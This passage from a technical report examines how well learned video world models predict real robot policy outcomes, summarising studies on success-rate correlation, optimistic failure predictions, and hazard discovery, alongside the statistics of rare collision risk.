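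The method is much less useful for rare collisions. If 60 real trials contain no collision, the 95% upper limit on the risk is still 4.9%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a collision, and simulated runs can replace them only if one assumes that the simulator is right about collisions. Real trials are better used to measure frequent events that affect the risk. With 279 advisories, engineers could estimate a 10% share of slow pilots with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, then use that estimate in the simulator.

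### Learned world models as test environments

Building a conventional simulator of a kitchen or workshop takes a lot of work, so robotics researchers have begun to use video world models to test policies as well as train them. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines a good evaluator as one that preserves policies' real-world ranking, success rates and risk profile. World models have done best on ranking.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compared a video model with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. It also predicted that unfamiliar objects to pick up would reduce success the most, followed by a new background and then distracting toys. Its predictions for these changes had a correlation of 0.86 with the real success rates.

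*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even better match, with a correlation of 0.983 between real and predicted success rates across six policies with 90 real sessions each. This test was easier in one respect, because the world model was given each policy's sequence of actions, so the policy didn't have to react to the generated video. In normal use, an error in the video can lead the policy to take a wrong action, which leads to further errors.

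*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) let policies react to the generated video and got much worse results. It tested seven world models against a conventional simulator on 20 tasks with five policies. Within a task, the best model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's. A rerun of the simulator had a correlation of 0.942 with the original run, so chance explains little of the difference. The models' figures for how often policies chose a wrong goal or carried out a right one badly were also off, by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for the rerun.

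A high correlation across policies doesn't mean that a world model predicts individual trials correctly. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time and another 50%, and a model assigns successes at random at those rates. It would rank the policies correctly but give no information about which trials fail. The paired method needs predicted and real outcomes to correlate across individual trials of the same policy, so even a correlation of 0.983 across policies doesn't establish that a world model would save any real trials.

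For safety, the most worrying error is a predicted success where the real robot would fail. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 world models actions that should fail, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early. Nine of the 12 showed a success more than half the time. Further training on one robot's mostly successful demonstrations made this worse. In one model, it raised task completion under normal actions from 14% to 92%, but cut the share of failures that the model correctly showed as failures from 49% to 23%. A larger version correctly showed only 13%, with or without the extra training.

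*DreamTrue* (2026) found the same problem and reduced it. The world models it used for comparison tended to show the task as completed after a failed grasp, mostly for policies with low success rates. Training on what happens after altered actions cut the average error in predicted success rates, relative to a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of that size is small enough for comparing robot policies but far too large for estimating collision risks of a fraction of a percent. The Veo model's success rates were too low, so the direction of the error varies between models and there is no standard correction.

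World models can also miss the point at which a small change makes a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate in the simulator changed by at least 30 percentage points. In 95% of comparisons, the world models predicted a smaller change. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, but two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. The 95% figure is partly due to choosing pairs with large changes, which an inaccurate model is more likely to underestimate than overestimate. Even so, the models were often wrong about which scene in a pair was more difficult. Adding pairs with no real change would show whether the models also give false alarms.

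These models are more useful for finding dangers than for estimating how likely they are. The Google DeepMind team edited hazards into pictures of real scenes and ran a policy in video that the Veo model generated from them. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed it with scissors still lying on it. The team then repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. A false alarm requires only one further check. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the model may have turned a failure into a success. Veo was also unreliable at simulating contact between small objects, sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, and generated only eight seconds at a time, so it would miss any danger that takes longer to develop.
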